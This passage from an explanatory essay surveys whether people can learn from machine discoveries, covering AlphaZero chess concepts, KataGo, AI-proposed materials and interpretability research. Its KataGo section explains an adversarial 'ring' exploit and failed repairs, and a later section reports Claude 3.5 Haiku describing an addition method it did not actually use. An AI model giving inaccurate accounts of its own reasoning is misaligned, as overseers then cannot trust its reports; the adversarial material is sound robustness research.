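The paper reports a gain of 6 points for the fourth player, but the counts work out to 9. Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

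One puzzle illustrates what they had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural way to bring out a piece. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. A few moves later White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points of material for six on the usual scale, and gets no immediate attack. White still stands better because the pawn move has weakened Black's king, and the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

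The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept and two of the second four, and called one of AlphaZero's ideas in another puzzle "not natural". Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar in chess, so what is new is how AlphaZero combines them and when it evaluates the sacrifice as worthwhile. Schut and colleagues suggest that people start with fixed expectations about which ideas matter in a position, whereas AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other.

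With so few players and puzzles, the scores are weak evidence. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but scores rose on eight concepts and fell on two, so the usual formula gives at least 0.3. Even so, chance alone would be fairly unlikely to produce a gain that large.

A bigger problem is that the study had no control group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have warmed up. They may also have learned only that the answers would be strange, and started to look for strange moves. The researchers mention this last possibility but think such experienced players are less prone to it. They could have tested it by showing other grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions. They made that comparison when they taught the early version of AlphaZero. They call the result a proof of concept.

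The study also tests only part of what understanding requires. The grandmasters could predict some new cases without the machine, but nobody has stated the concepts briefly. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind the queen sacrifice as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, and admit that it isn't clear exactly what its positions have in common. The grandmasters also weren't asked to teach the concept to another player.

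### Whether people can know why such moves work

Li argues that some machine strategies will stay beyond people for physical reasons. Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is a physical constant. A thinker with power P can therefore process at most about

B = Pt / (kT ln 2)

bits in a time t. Li holds that a thinker can grasp a change as a single step only if the shortest description of that change fits within B. To understand a move, people have to break the strategy behind it into steps that are small enough for them. A machine with far more power might follow a strategy that cannot be broken up in this way. People could then see that it wins and memorise the results, but never learn why. Li calls this "Check-but-never-Know" and gives move 37 as the leading example.

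The formula does not support the example. For a brain that uses 20 watts at body temperature, the formula allows about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, while a complete record of a million Go positions takes less than a billion bits. Brains surely work far below this limit, so how they are built limits what people can follow, and experiments are a better guide to that than thermodynamics. Li's argument also depends on the condition that the strategy cannot be broken up, and Li does not show that this is true of move 37.

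The evidence from players counts against the claim that people can only memorise. Professional Go players improved in positions they had never seen, and on moves that differed from the program's. The grandmasters improved on new puzzles, although that result is less certain because there was no control group. So people can learn at least some of a superhuman program's ideas. A weaker version of Li's claim, that people cannot learn some of them, could still be true. The grandmasters still missed 27 of the last 51 puzzles, and the researchers had chosen those concepts partly because another program could learn them from a few examples, which would have excluded any concept that cannot be taught by example.

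People cannot check a Go move the way they can check a chess endgame move against an exact table, because nobody has worked out perfect play on a full-sized Go board. They know that the programs win and that other programs trained in much the same way agree with them, but those programs can all be wrong about the same move.

### A blind spot that amateurs can use

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained a second program for the sole purpose of beating KataGo. It played over and over against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It found a trick that works like this:

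1. Make a small, safe group of stones and let KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring.
2. Surround the ring from outside, without hurrying.
3. Fill the last empty points next to the ring and capture all of it.

KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attacking program, which otherwise played Go badly, won 97 per cent of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo that made about 4,000 search passes per move.

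People could use the trick as well. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, studied it and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero, another superhuman program, when each was making 100,000 search passes per move. The same player won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server. In one of those games, the player had loosely surrounded the program's ring by move 133 and captured it at move 237, so the program had about fifty turns in between. The player beat the program even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap normally meant for beginners.

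In this case, people completely understood a machine's discovery. They can state it in three lines, teach it, and use it against other programs without help. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) adds that it is easy to tell novices how to defend against it.

Beginners can defend a ring of stones because they know the rule for capture and can trace the stones all the way round. KataGo's network has apparently learned something that predicts whether a group is safe in most positions but fails for rings. It generalised by induction from examples that seldom included rings. It still beats professionals in ordinary games. People had blind spots too, and needed AlphaGo to make them reconsider the fifth line. But a novice can correct the mistake with rings after one explanation, whereas KataGo has needed a great many examples and still makes it.

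Tseng and colleagues tested three repairs. KataGo's developer had already tried the simplest, starting a small share of the program's training games from positions with rings. The updated program beat the original attacker every time. But the researchers then trained new attackers, and one won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version by using the same trick with a larger, longer ring, even when KataGo made 65,536 search passes per move. Another attacker exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating a position.

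In the second repair, an attacker and a defender took turns improving for nine rounds. The final defender beat every attacker from the earlier rounds, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defender, won 81 per cent of its games when the defender made 512 search passes per move. More search made the defender harder to beat but did not remove the weakness. The new rings looked much like the old ones to people and were no harder for them to defend.

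The third repair replaced KataGo's network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Most language models are also transformers. The new program reached professional strength but lost to the same trick. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that the weakness comes from how these programs train. When a program plays only against itself, its opponent misjudges rings in the same way, so the program rarely loses a game because of the mistake.

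## 2023–2026: Materials proposed by neural networks in large numbers

The neural networks that propose new materials learn mostly from quantum-mechanical calculations. These calculations are more reliable than the games KataGo plays against itself, but a network can learn their faults in the same way.

### When a crystal counts as stable

The formation energy of a compound is its energy minus the energy of the pure elements it contains. Chemists usually give it in electronvolts (eV) per atom. If it is negative, the elements release energy when they combine, but the compound may still be unstable because it could release more energy by splitting into other compounds.

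Suppose that element A has an energy of 0 and the compound AB has a formation energy of −0.50 eV per atom. A program proposes a crystal A₃B at −0.23. The four atoms in A₃B could instead form two atoms of A and one unit of AB:

A₃B: 4 × (−0.23) = −0.92 eV

2A + AB: 2 × 0 + 2 × (−0.50) = −1.00 eV

The mixture's energy is lower by 0.08 eV, or 0.02 eV per atom, so A₃B is unstable. The same comparison can be drawn on a graph with the share of B on the horizontal axis and the energy per atom on the vertical axis. A straight line from A to AB passes through −0.25 eV where a quarter of the atoms are B, and A₃B lies 0.02 eV above it. The convex hull is the lowest chain of such lines, like a string pulled tight underneath all the points. A compound on the hull cannot lower its energy by splitting up, so chemists count it as stable.

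Whether a compound counts as stable depends on which other compounds are known. If a search finds A₇B at −0.13, it joins the hull because it is below the line from A to AB, which is at −0.125 for that composition. If the search then finds a lower-energy arrangement of A₃B at −0.27, the new line from A to A₃B is at −0.135 for A₇B's composition, so A₇B is no longer on the hull.

The hull describes crystals at absolute zero, so it is only a guide to what people can make. Diamond lies slightly above graphite in energy but lasts indefinitely, while some compounds on the hull have never been made in a laboratory. Researchers usually calculate the energies with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical method that uses the density of a crystal's electrons instead of tracking each one.

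### GNoME

In November 2023 a group at Google DeepMind announced a very large addition to the hull. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, describe the system behind it, GNoME, which works in a loop:

1. **Propose candidates.** A program takes a known crystal and replaces some of its elements with others. Earlier programs favoured replacements that were common in known crystals. The group gave rare ones a better chance and let the program replace only some of an element's atoms. This produced more than a billion candidates.
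2. **Estimate their energy.** A message-passing network, the type that picked out halicin, predicts each candidate's energy. It links atoms that are less than 4 ångströms apart and usually makes three rounds of updates. Ten such networks make separate estimates, and the program takes the median.
3. **Discard the worst.** The program compares each estimate with the hull and drops candidates that lie too far above it.
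4. **Check the rest.** A DFT calculation lets the atoms settle into the nearest low-energy arrangement and works out its energy.
5. **Retrain.** The results become new training data, and the stable crystals become starting points for further candidates.

A second version of the loop gives the network only a chemical formula. If the formula looks promising, a program uses DFT to test 100 random arrangements of its atoms. The group relaxed the textbook rule that the charges in a formula must balance, because applying it strictly would have excluded compounds such as Li₁₅Si₄.

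The networks first trained on about 69,000 materials. After six rounds of the loop, their average error had fallen from 0.021 to 0.011 eV per atom, which made them useful, though still not accurate enough to settle a case like A₃B reliably. At the start, DFT confirmed fewer than 6 per cent of the crystals that the networks selected by structure, and by the end more than 80 per cent. For the version that used only formulas, the share rose from under 3 per cent to 33 per cent.

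GNoME found 2.2 million crystals that were stable compared with those in earlier databases. Many were unstable when compared with one another, which left 381,000 on the final hull. Researchers had previously known of about 48,000 stable crystals. Experimenters had independently made 736 of GNoME's crystals. This is good evidence that the method can find real compounds, but it doesn't give a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others. When Merchant and colleagues repeated some calculations with a more accurate form of DFT, 84 per cent of the crystals with two or three elements remained stable.

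In DeepMind's announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, Merchant and Cubuk (2023) wrote that the roughly 380,000 stable crystals "could power future technologies". Chemists soon began to examine the crystals on the list.

### Familiar crystals with unfamiliar formulas

One entry has the formula Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁. Hafnium and zirconium are among the most similar elements in the periodic table, and niobium can probably replace either of them in a crystal like this one. Writing M for any of the three gives M₁₆Ir₈N₄, which simplifies to M₄Ir₂N. Chemists described the zirconium version, Zr₄Ir₂N, in 1967.

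In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined this example and nine others, picked at random from GNoME's 384,870 published structures. They found that every one was based on a known crystal. Their main complaint was that GNoME's entries put each element in its own fixed positions, whereas in real crystals similar elements usually share positions at random.

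The reason is that the DFT calculations are for absolute zero. At higher temperatures, a crystal's stability depends on its free energy, which disorder lowers. When equal numbers of two elements share positions at random, the free energy falls by kT ln 2 per position, or about 0.06 eV at 1,000 kelvin. Separating two nearly identical metals into an orderly arrangement seldom lowers the energy by that much. Because the calculations leave out the effect of disorder, they can predict an orderly arrangement that would never form in a furnace.

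Separating similar atoms also makes a crystal less symmetric, and this effect is visible across the whole database. The database's four most common symmetry types, which make up about 34 per cent of its entries, all lack a centre of symmetry. In the main database of known inorganic crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks such a centre, and it accounts for about 1 per cent of structures. GNoME's group had reported more than 45,500 new structural patterns, but some may be known patterns with an artificial order.

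About 11 per cent of the entries are impractical because they contain radioactive elements such as actinium, promethium and plutonium. A ton of uranium ore yields less than a milligram of actinium.

Cheetham and Seshadri concluded that there was "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. They did find GNoME's overall proportions of elements believable, and they expected its list to contain some striking compounds. Their random sample is too small to rule this out. If one entry in twenty were strikingly new, the full list would contain some 19,000 such entries, but a sample of ten would include none of them about 60 per cent of the time.

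### A-Lab and its corrected count

A calculation can't show that a crystal will form, so a group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California built a laboratory where robots make predicted compounds. Berkeley Lab's *Meet the autonomous lab of the future* (2023) said that this "A-Lab" could process 50 to 100 times as many samples as a person. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

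For each target, a program trained on published recipes finds similar known materials and suggests starting powders, and another program suggests a temperature. Robots mix the powders, heat them for four hours, grind the product and measure how it scatters X-rays. Crystals scatter X-rays strongly at certain angles, producing a pattern of peaks that neural networks use to identify what is in the powder.

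If the target makes up less than half of the product, a further program plans another attempt. People built two assumptions into it: that powders react two at a time, and that a route should avoid intermediate products that leave little energy for the last step. The first route to CaFe₂P₂O₉, for example, produced two phosphates that would release only 0.008 eV per atom in turning into the target. The program found a route through CaFe₃P₃O₁₃ that left 0.077 eV per atom for the last step, and the yield rose by about 70 per cent. It applied the two assumptions to a list of reactions that grew to 88 as the experiments went on, and a chemist can follow its reasoning completely.

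In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reexamined the X-ray patterns from 36 robotic syntheses that A-Lab had classed as full successes, and concluded that none had produced a new material. In 24 of these, the target was an ordered version of a known disordered compound, and the data did not show that the product was ordered. In 18, the proposed crystal structure fitted the X-ray pattern very badly. Some results had both problems.

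Mg₃NiO₄ is one of their clearest cases. In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel occupy separate positions, which should cause an extra X-ray peak near 21 degrees. The peak was missing. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide both have the structure of table salt, and they mix in any proportion. The width of the mixed crystal's repeating cell lies on a straight line between the widths for the two pure oxides, which are 4.214 and 4.172 ångströms. For three parts magnesium to one part nickel, this gives

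¾ × 4.214 + ¼ × 4.172 = 4.2035.

A-Lab's crystal measured 4.2031. The robots had almost certainly made an ordinary mixture that chemists had studied for years as a catalyst.

Five other products were variants of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used. One of them contains tin and antimony, whose atoms differ by a single electron. X-rays scatter almost identically from both, so A-Lab could not have demonstrated the predicted ordered arrangement of the two elements even if that arrangement had existed.

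The Berkeley group (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) published its formal reply, *Author Correction*, in January 2026. The group explained that "new" had meant new to the platform, not necessarily new to science. They had reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes, while the other four were inconclusive. They dropped one more compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. The corrected total is 36 of 57 targets, and the original paper's title no longer contains the word "novel".

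The correction doesn't resolve every disagreement. The Berkeley group counts a target as made even if its atoms are partly disordered, whereas Leeman and colleagues want evidence of the feature that is supposed to distinguish the target from known compounds. Leeman's standard is the right one for a claim of discovery, though the Berkeley group's is reasonable for testing whether robots can follow a recipe to a compound with the intended composition.

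People needed more than two years to agree on how many of about 40 powders made by A-Lab contained the intended compound, whereas a small program can check every step of a formal proof. An experiment settles a question only if someone can interpret the measurement, and automatic interpretation was the weakest part of A-Lab's system.

Its attempts to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ all produced LaMnO₃ instead, a well-known compound that DFT places 0.12 eV per atom above the hull. DFT probably overestimates the energy of LaMnO₃, which makes La₅Mn₅O₁₆ look more stable than it is. A network trained on such energies will repeat the error, and a second DFT calculation of the same kind won't reveal it.

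### MatterGen

GNoME filters candidates, so someone who wants a very stiff material has to search the list for one. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) present MatterGen, a Microsoft system that starts from the desired property. They trained it on 607,683 crystals using diffusion, a method also common in image generators.

During training, a program gradually scrambles a known crystal by moving its atoms at random, distorting the repeating cell and blanking out the names of the elements, until the crystal is unrecognisable. A neural network learns to undo a little of this damage at a time. To make a new crystal, MatterGen starts from a random arrangement and applies the network's corrections repeatedly. To generate crystals with a desired property, such as stiffness or magnetism, the researchers add small adjustable parts to the network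 and train it further on crystals for which that property is known. At each step of generation, the network then calculates one correction that takes the desired property into account and one that ignores it, and MatterGen uses the difference between them to push the crystal towards that property.

When MatterGen generated crystals without a specific request, 75 per cent of a sample of 1,024 lay within 0.1 eV per atom of a hull the researchers had built from 850,384 known and predicted structures. Zeni and colleagues count these as stable, a generous standard that A₃B in the example above would easily meet. Only 3 per cent lay below the hull. More impressively, MatterGen produced over 2,000 crystals that experimenters had already made but that were not in its training data.

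Zeni and colleagues tested the result of one request in the laboratory. The request was for a bulk modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists compression, of 200 gigapascals (GPa). MatterGen proposed TaCr₂O₆, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and DFT calculations gave a bulk modulus of 222 GPa. The measured value was within 20 per cent of the request, or between 160 and 240 GPa. This was a fairly easy target, since common oxides such as titanium dioxide also fall in that range. The researchers also made harder requests, including one for more than 400 GPa, but checked those results only by calculation.

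People also dispute whether the compound was new. In the proposed crystal, tantalum and chromium occupy separate positions, but in the synthesized powder they share positions at random. In 2025 the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued that the powder was a disordered tantalum–chromium oxide reported in 1972 and already included in MatterGen's training data. The older compound has one chromium atom for each tantalum atom, whereas TaCr₂O₆ has two. Juelsholt's reading is plausible because the researchers' own X-ray analysis showed separate chromium oxide in the sample, so some of the chromium had not entered the crystal.

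Zeni and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem by comparing their crystals with 117,652 known disordered structures, using a program designed to recognise ordered versions of them. The objection came up anyway, which suggests that judging novelty is hard to automate. TaCr₂O₆ is evidence that MatterGen can propose a material that people can make and that has roughly the requested stiffness, but it is poor evidence that MatterGen can find materials chemists have missed.

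### Agents, robots and the missing surprise

Newer laboratories give more of the planning to language models. *Artificial intelligence-driven autonomous laboratory for accelerating chemical discovery* describes ChemAgents, in which one language-model program coordinates four others with separate jobs, such as reading the literature, designing experiments and running computations. In another system in the same review, mobile robots carry samples between ordinary laboratory instruments, and a rule-based planner chooses the next reaction. These systems automate steps that chemists already carry out, so how strange their results are depends on what they find rather than how they are organised.

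Researchers have also begun to use MatterGen for their own problems. *Diffusion–Model–Driven Discovery of Ferroelectrics for Photocurrent Applications* reports a search for ferroelectrics, crystals with a built-in electric polarisation that a voltage can reverse. The researchers generated and screened 12,800 candidates because they had too few labelled examples to request the property directly. The paper adds that diffusion models do well with oxides and nitrides, which are plentiful in the databases, but much worse with carbides and compounds rich in rare earths, which are less common there. It also says the models become unreliable for cells with more than 20 atoms, the limit in MatterGen's training data.

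There is less evidence about how much such tools help ordinary industrial research. In May 2025, MIT disowned a widely cited paper by one of its doctoral students that had claimed large gains in materials discovery at a company. MIT said it had no confidence in the data.

As of October 2026, no one seems to have reported a machine-proposed material whose behaviour required new physics to explain. Transparent sodium could be explained by applying known quantum mechanics in a new way, and it is more surprising than any of the crystals from GNoME, A-Lab or MatterGen described here.

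### Interpolation or unstated chemistry

The simplest account of these networks is that they interpolate, estimating an unknown value from known ones around it. The calculation for magnesium–nickel oxide does this with two known values and a straight line, while a network uses hundreds of thousands of examples and a far more complicated curve. On this account, GNoME is a fast substitute for DFT. The difference is practical, because people with unlimited time could run DFT on all billion candidates without needing the network.

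Much of the evidence fits this account. GNoME's networks learned from DFT energies, and researchers also used DFT to check the candidates the networks selected. Most of the candidates came from substituting elements in known crystals. Diffusion models did poorly on carbides and rare-earth compounds, as one would expect of interpolation, which becomes unreliable where examples are sparse.

Still, the networks predict a crystal's energy without solving equations for the electrons, so they must have learned regularities that connect the arrangement of atoms with their energy. For the version given only formulas, a third of the formulas it selected led to a stable crystal, compared with 1 per cent in earlier work, and nobody has written down the rules it uses. Merchant and colleagues also found that networks trained on crystals with up to four elements could make accurate predictions for crystals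 with five or six, which they consider a sign that the networks can go beyond their training data.

That last result may be less remarkable than it sounds. Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁ has five elements, but to a chemist it has only three kinds of atom. A network that has learned that hafnium behaves like zirconium can treat the crystal as a familiar one. The network learned this similarity from energies alone, but chemists have known about it for a century. AlphaZero similarly arrived at many human chess concepts without studying human games. Showing how far the networks generalise would require a separate count of the crystals that don't simplify in this way.

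The two accounts are also more compatible than they first appear. Any correct regularity about the energies of crystals follows from quantum mechanics, as a lemma follows from axioms, but it can still be new and valuable because it replaces a long calculation with a short one. A program found one such regularity, the improved tolerance factor for perovskites, which people can use with a calculator. GNoME's regularities, by contrast, are spread over the weights of its networks, and its developers measured how well the networks predict without trying to state what the networks had learned. So people can check the results and usually understand the crystals, but they can't yet restate or teach how GNoME chooses them.

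Interpolation seems to explain most of what these systems have produced so far. Where chemists and networks have disagreed about disorder, the chemists have mostly been right. A harder test would be to remove a whole family of compounds with no close chemical relatives from the training data and see whether a network could still predict which members people can make. If it could, it would have learned something more general than resemblance. Chemists could then look for a short rule that gives the same predictions, as Bartel and colleagues did for perovskites.

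## 2023–2026: How language models reason, inside and in words

Researchers have found the short rule that a few small neural networks use to produce their answers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed a network that had learned to add on a 113-hour clock, where the count returns to zero after 112, so 100 + 20 is 7. A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total is too large. The network instead turns each number into an angle and combines the angles.

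### Adding by rotation

The method also works on an ordinary clock. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 o'clock is at 270 degrees and 5 o'clock at 150. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles x and y using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 9 + 5, the first gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock.

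The network then gives every possible answer a score of cos(x + y − z), where z is the angle of that answer. The right answer scores 1. On a single clock with 113 hours, though, the neighbouring answers would score 0.998. The network widens the gap by using five clocks that run at different speeds. Going from one number to the next moves their hands by 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a full turn. If the five scores count equally, the right answer gets a total of 5 and its neighbours get about −2.

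Any correct method would give the same answers, so Nanda and colleagues had to look inside the network. They found waves at these five speeds in its weights, and 433 of the 512 units in its main layer each mostly followed a single speed. They then removed the five speeds from the network's output, which reduced it to guessing. Removing everything else instead slightly improved its performance.

The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. After about 1,400 rounds it had memorised those sums but still failed on the rest. Over the next 8,000 rounds the rotation method gradually formed alongside the memorised answers, and the network became accurate on new sums only after that. Throughout, the training procedure pushed the weights to be small, and networks trained without this or some similar pressure never learned to solve new sums. This fits Minsky's argument that limited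 resources drive a mind towards general ideas.

Similar networks learned to multiply on such a clock, but researchers found waves of every speed in them, and the method seemed different and harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the analysis, which had arranged the numbers by size. On a clock with 7 hours, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then 1 again. Since 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, their product is 3⁷, which is the same as 3¹, or 3, because the powers repeat every six steps. So multiplying numbers amounts to adding their exponents on a clock with six hours. When researchers arrange the numbers by exponent instead, most of the waves disappear and the network turns out to be adding by rotation again.

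The network's method relied on mathematics that people had known for centuries, but it looked obscure until someone tried the right arrangement. Anyone who stopped at the first analysis could have mistaken it for a kind of reasoning that people cannot follow.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

A language model is a much larger network that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. They looked for recurring patterns in the model's internal activity and labelled each by the inputs that triggered it.

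The model adds the two numbers along two paths at once. One path gives a rough estimate of the sum, somewhere near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and a pattern that responds to "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to "ends in 5". Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. The second path uses memorised one-digit sums, as most people do, but few people would combine these with a rough estimate instead of carrying.

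When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. It had learned to explain addition from texts written by people, but its own method of adding came from whatever weight adjustments reduced its errors.

The pattern for 6 and 9 also became active where nobody had written a sum. In a scientific citation, for example, the model had to predict the year volume 36 of a journal appeared. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the answer was 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this pattern with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The experiment is good evidence that the pattern helps produce the answer. It also means people can use the pattern to predict what the model will do in a case very different from the one where they found it.

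Other language models may add somewhat differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* and found that they represent numbers along a kind of helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. Height on the helix can represent a number's rough size, while the angle, which repeats with each turn, can represent its last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating this helix, much as the small network rotates its clocks.

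People can understand a machine's method even if hardly any person would choose it. A few lines are enough to explain the rotation method to a student who knows some trigonometry. The language model's own account of its addition gives correct sums but describes steps that the model did not take. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes explanations that match only a network's outputs from those that also match what the network does at each stage. Only the second kind explains how the network works.

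### Concepts that people have no words for

Explanatory optimism is the conjecture that humans can understand everything important in a network's behaviour. Addition is an easy case for it because people already had all the concepts they needed. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that research into networks' inner workings depends on this conjecture, since the research would be hopeless if people couldn't understand the methods that networks learn. That gives researchers a reason to adopt the conjecture as a working assumption, but doesn't make it more likely to be true. Their successes are evidence for it, but weaker evidence than they might seem, because researchers choose problems they hope to solve. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to explain even a network with a single layer and a single task.

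*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people tend to see familiar concepts in networks because they are looking for them. A model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative may be using a concept that only roughly matches what people mean by "positive". The paper proposes inventing new words for machine concepts, as people do when they often need to refer to something that has no short name.

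A new word is useful only if people learn to apply it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that the model could teach people by giving examples of a concept, setting quizzes to find out what they have misunderstood, and then testing whether they can recognise the concept in new cases. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts took this kind of test, but they had no teacher who could answer questions.

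Sometimes the missing concept shows up as a contradiction among familiar ones. Someone who sorts animals by "lives in the sea" and "feeds its young on milk" might expect no animal to do both, and would be puzzled by whales until they learned about mammals. *Concept frustration* (2026) looks for the same situation in networks, where a concept the network has learned makes familiar concepts relate in unexpected ways. When the researchers added the missing concept to the list that a network was supposed to use, the contradictions went away. Such contradictions give people a definite place to look for a new idea.

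*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) goes further and considers distinctions that a network makes and uses but that have no adequate counterpart in human concepts. The paper calls these "xeno-representations". It treats whether a network uses a distinction as a separate question from whether people can express it, so researchers could study a distinction by experiment before anyone understood it, much as doctors used anaesthetics before they knew how they worked. But a concept without a human counterpart today may gain one later. People had no concept of "mammal" either until someone thought of it. To show that a concept was alien in the strict sense, meaning that no translation could ever convey it, researchers would have to rule out every future explanation, and it's hard to see how any experiment could do that.

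### Whether networks arrive at the same ideas

Alien concepts would be rare if capable networks all tended towards the same ideas, but the evidence has been mixed even for networks that do addition on a clock. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier findings that small changes in training could lead to different mechanisms. One type of network used about half as many wave speeds as there were numbers on the clock, while another used only a few. The paper argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies all of them. The networks could share a method at one level and differ at another, like two people who do long division with different layouts.

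Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that larger networks trained on different kinds of data are approaching a shared representation of the world. For each captioned picture, they listed the other pictures that an image network treated as most similar to it, and the other captions that a language model treated as most similar to its caption. The two lists overlapped more as the models became more capable. But the best overlap was only about 0.16, where 1 would mean identical lists, and they said they didn't know whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

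People also took the photographs and wrote the captions, so the two kinds of network may agree partly because both learned from what people notice. AlphaZero is better evidence because it learned many human chess concepts without seeing a human game. Nobody has a comparable test for most of what a language model learns, because nearly all of its training data comes from people.

### A workspace made of words

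In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more surprising resemblance to people. They started from a neuroscience theory that specialised systems do most of the brain's work without awareness. According to the theory, a small amount of information enters a shared "workspace" that many systems can read, and people can report and reason with only that information.

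The researchers looked for internal activity that a language model could put into words. For every word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of activity makes the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts so that the pattern reflected a general readiness to use the word rather than what happened in one sentence. They then compared the model's activity at any moment with these patterns to list the words the model was close to using, including words it never wrote.

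Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers changed the contents of a model's workspace. In one test, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the workspace, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced its pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. In another test, they replaced "France" with "China" in the workspace for four questions, and the model gave China's capital, language, continent and currency. Four separate parts of its processing had apparently used the same entry.

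Much of the model's processing doesn't use the workspace. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. The model said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. When they removed the most active contents of the workspace, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at reasoning in several steps fell almost to zero.

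This suggests that at least some silent reasoning in language models goes through concepts that people have words for. But the method has one pattern for each item in the vocabulary, so it struggles to detect an idea with no single word and would miss an idea with no words at all. The workspace also accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Some of the lists make no sense to the researchers, and an alien concept could be among them. The researchers do not know whether these lists are noise, concepts that need several words, or "genuine content we are failing to recognize".

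The list also leaves out how the concepts are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could be parts of a correct thought or a confused one. Gurnee and colleagues expect that the model has further structure connecting the concepts, but their method cannot show it.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues call the finding a landmark but point to several differences from the brain. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the neuroscientific theory of a global workspace. The model's workspace holds about 25 concepts at once, but many overlap, and they may amount to about six separate ideas, compared with three or four for people. Signals in the brain keep circulating and can sustain a thought for as long as necessary, whereas information in the model passes through a fixed number of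 layers for each word. But the model can retrieve what it computed at any earlier point in the text, while human working memory fades within seconds.

Other contributors to the commentary doubt that the word "workspace" fits. In the original theory, the workspace connects separate specialised systems, and Gurnee and colleagues did not show that the model has such systems. Neel Nanda, who now leads a group at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on another model, which matters because Anthropic was studying its own product.

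Dehaene and Naccache also see a human parallel to the model's false account of how it adds. In experiments on "choice blindness", people give reasons for a choice they did not make. So a reasoner's mistaken report about its own method is not evidence of a nonhuman kind of reasoning, and it is a poor guide to the method in both people and machines.

### Reasoning on paper

A model with a fixed number of layers can carry out only a limited number of steps before it has to produce a word. But it can write down an intermediate result and read it again when it produces the next word. Engineers call the text it writes before its answer a chain of thought. Turing's clerk worked in much the same way, stopping after every step to leave a note on how to continue. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, cite a mathematical result that models can solve a larger class of problems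 with a chain of thought than without one.

Early language models wrote out steps mainly because they had learned from texts where people did. Since 2024, developers have also trained models with reinforcement learning. In the simplest form, the model writes many attempts at a problem with a known answer, and a program checks which attempts reach it. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make text like the successful attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, this checking needs no human judge.

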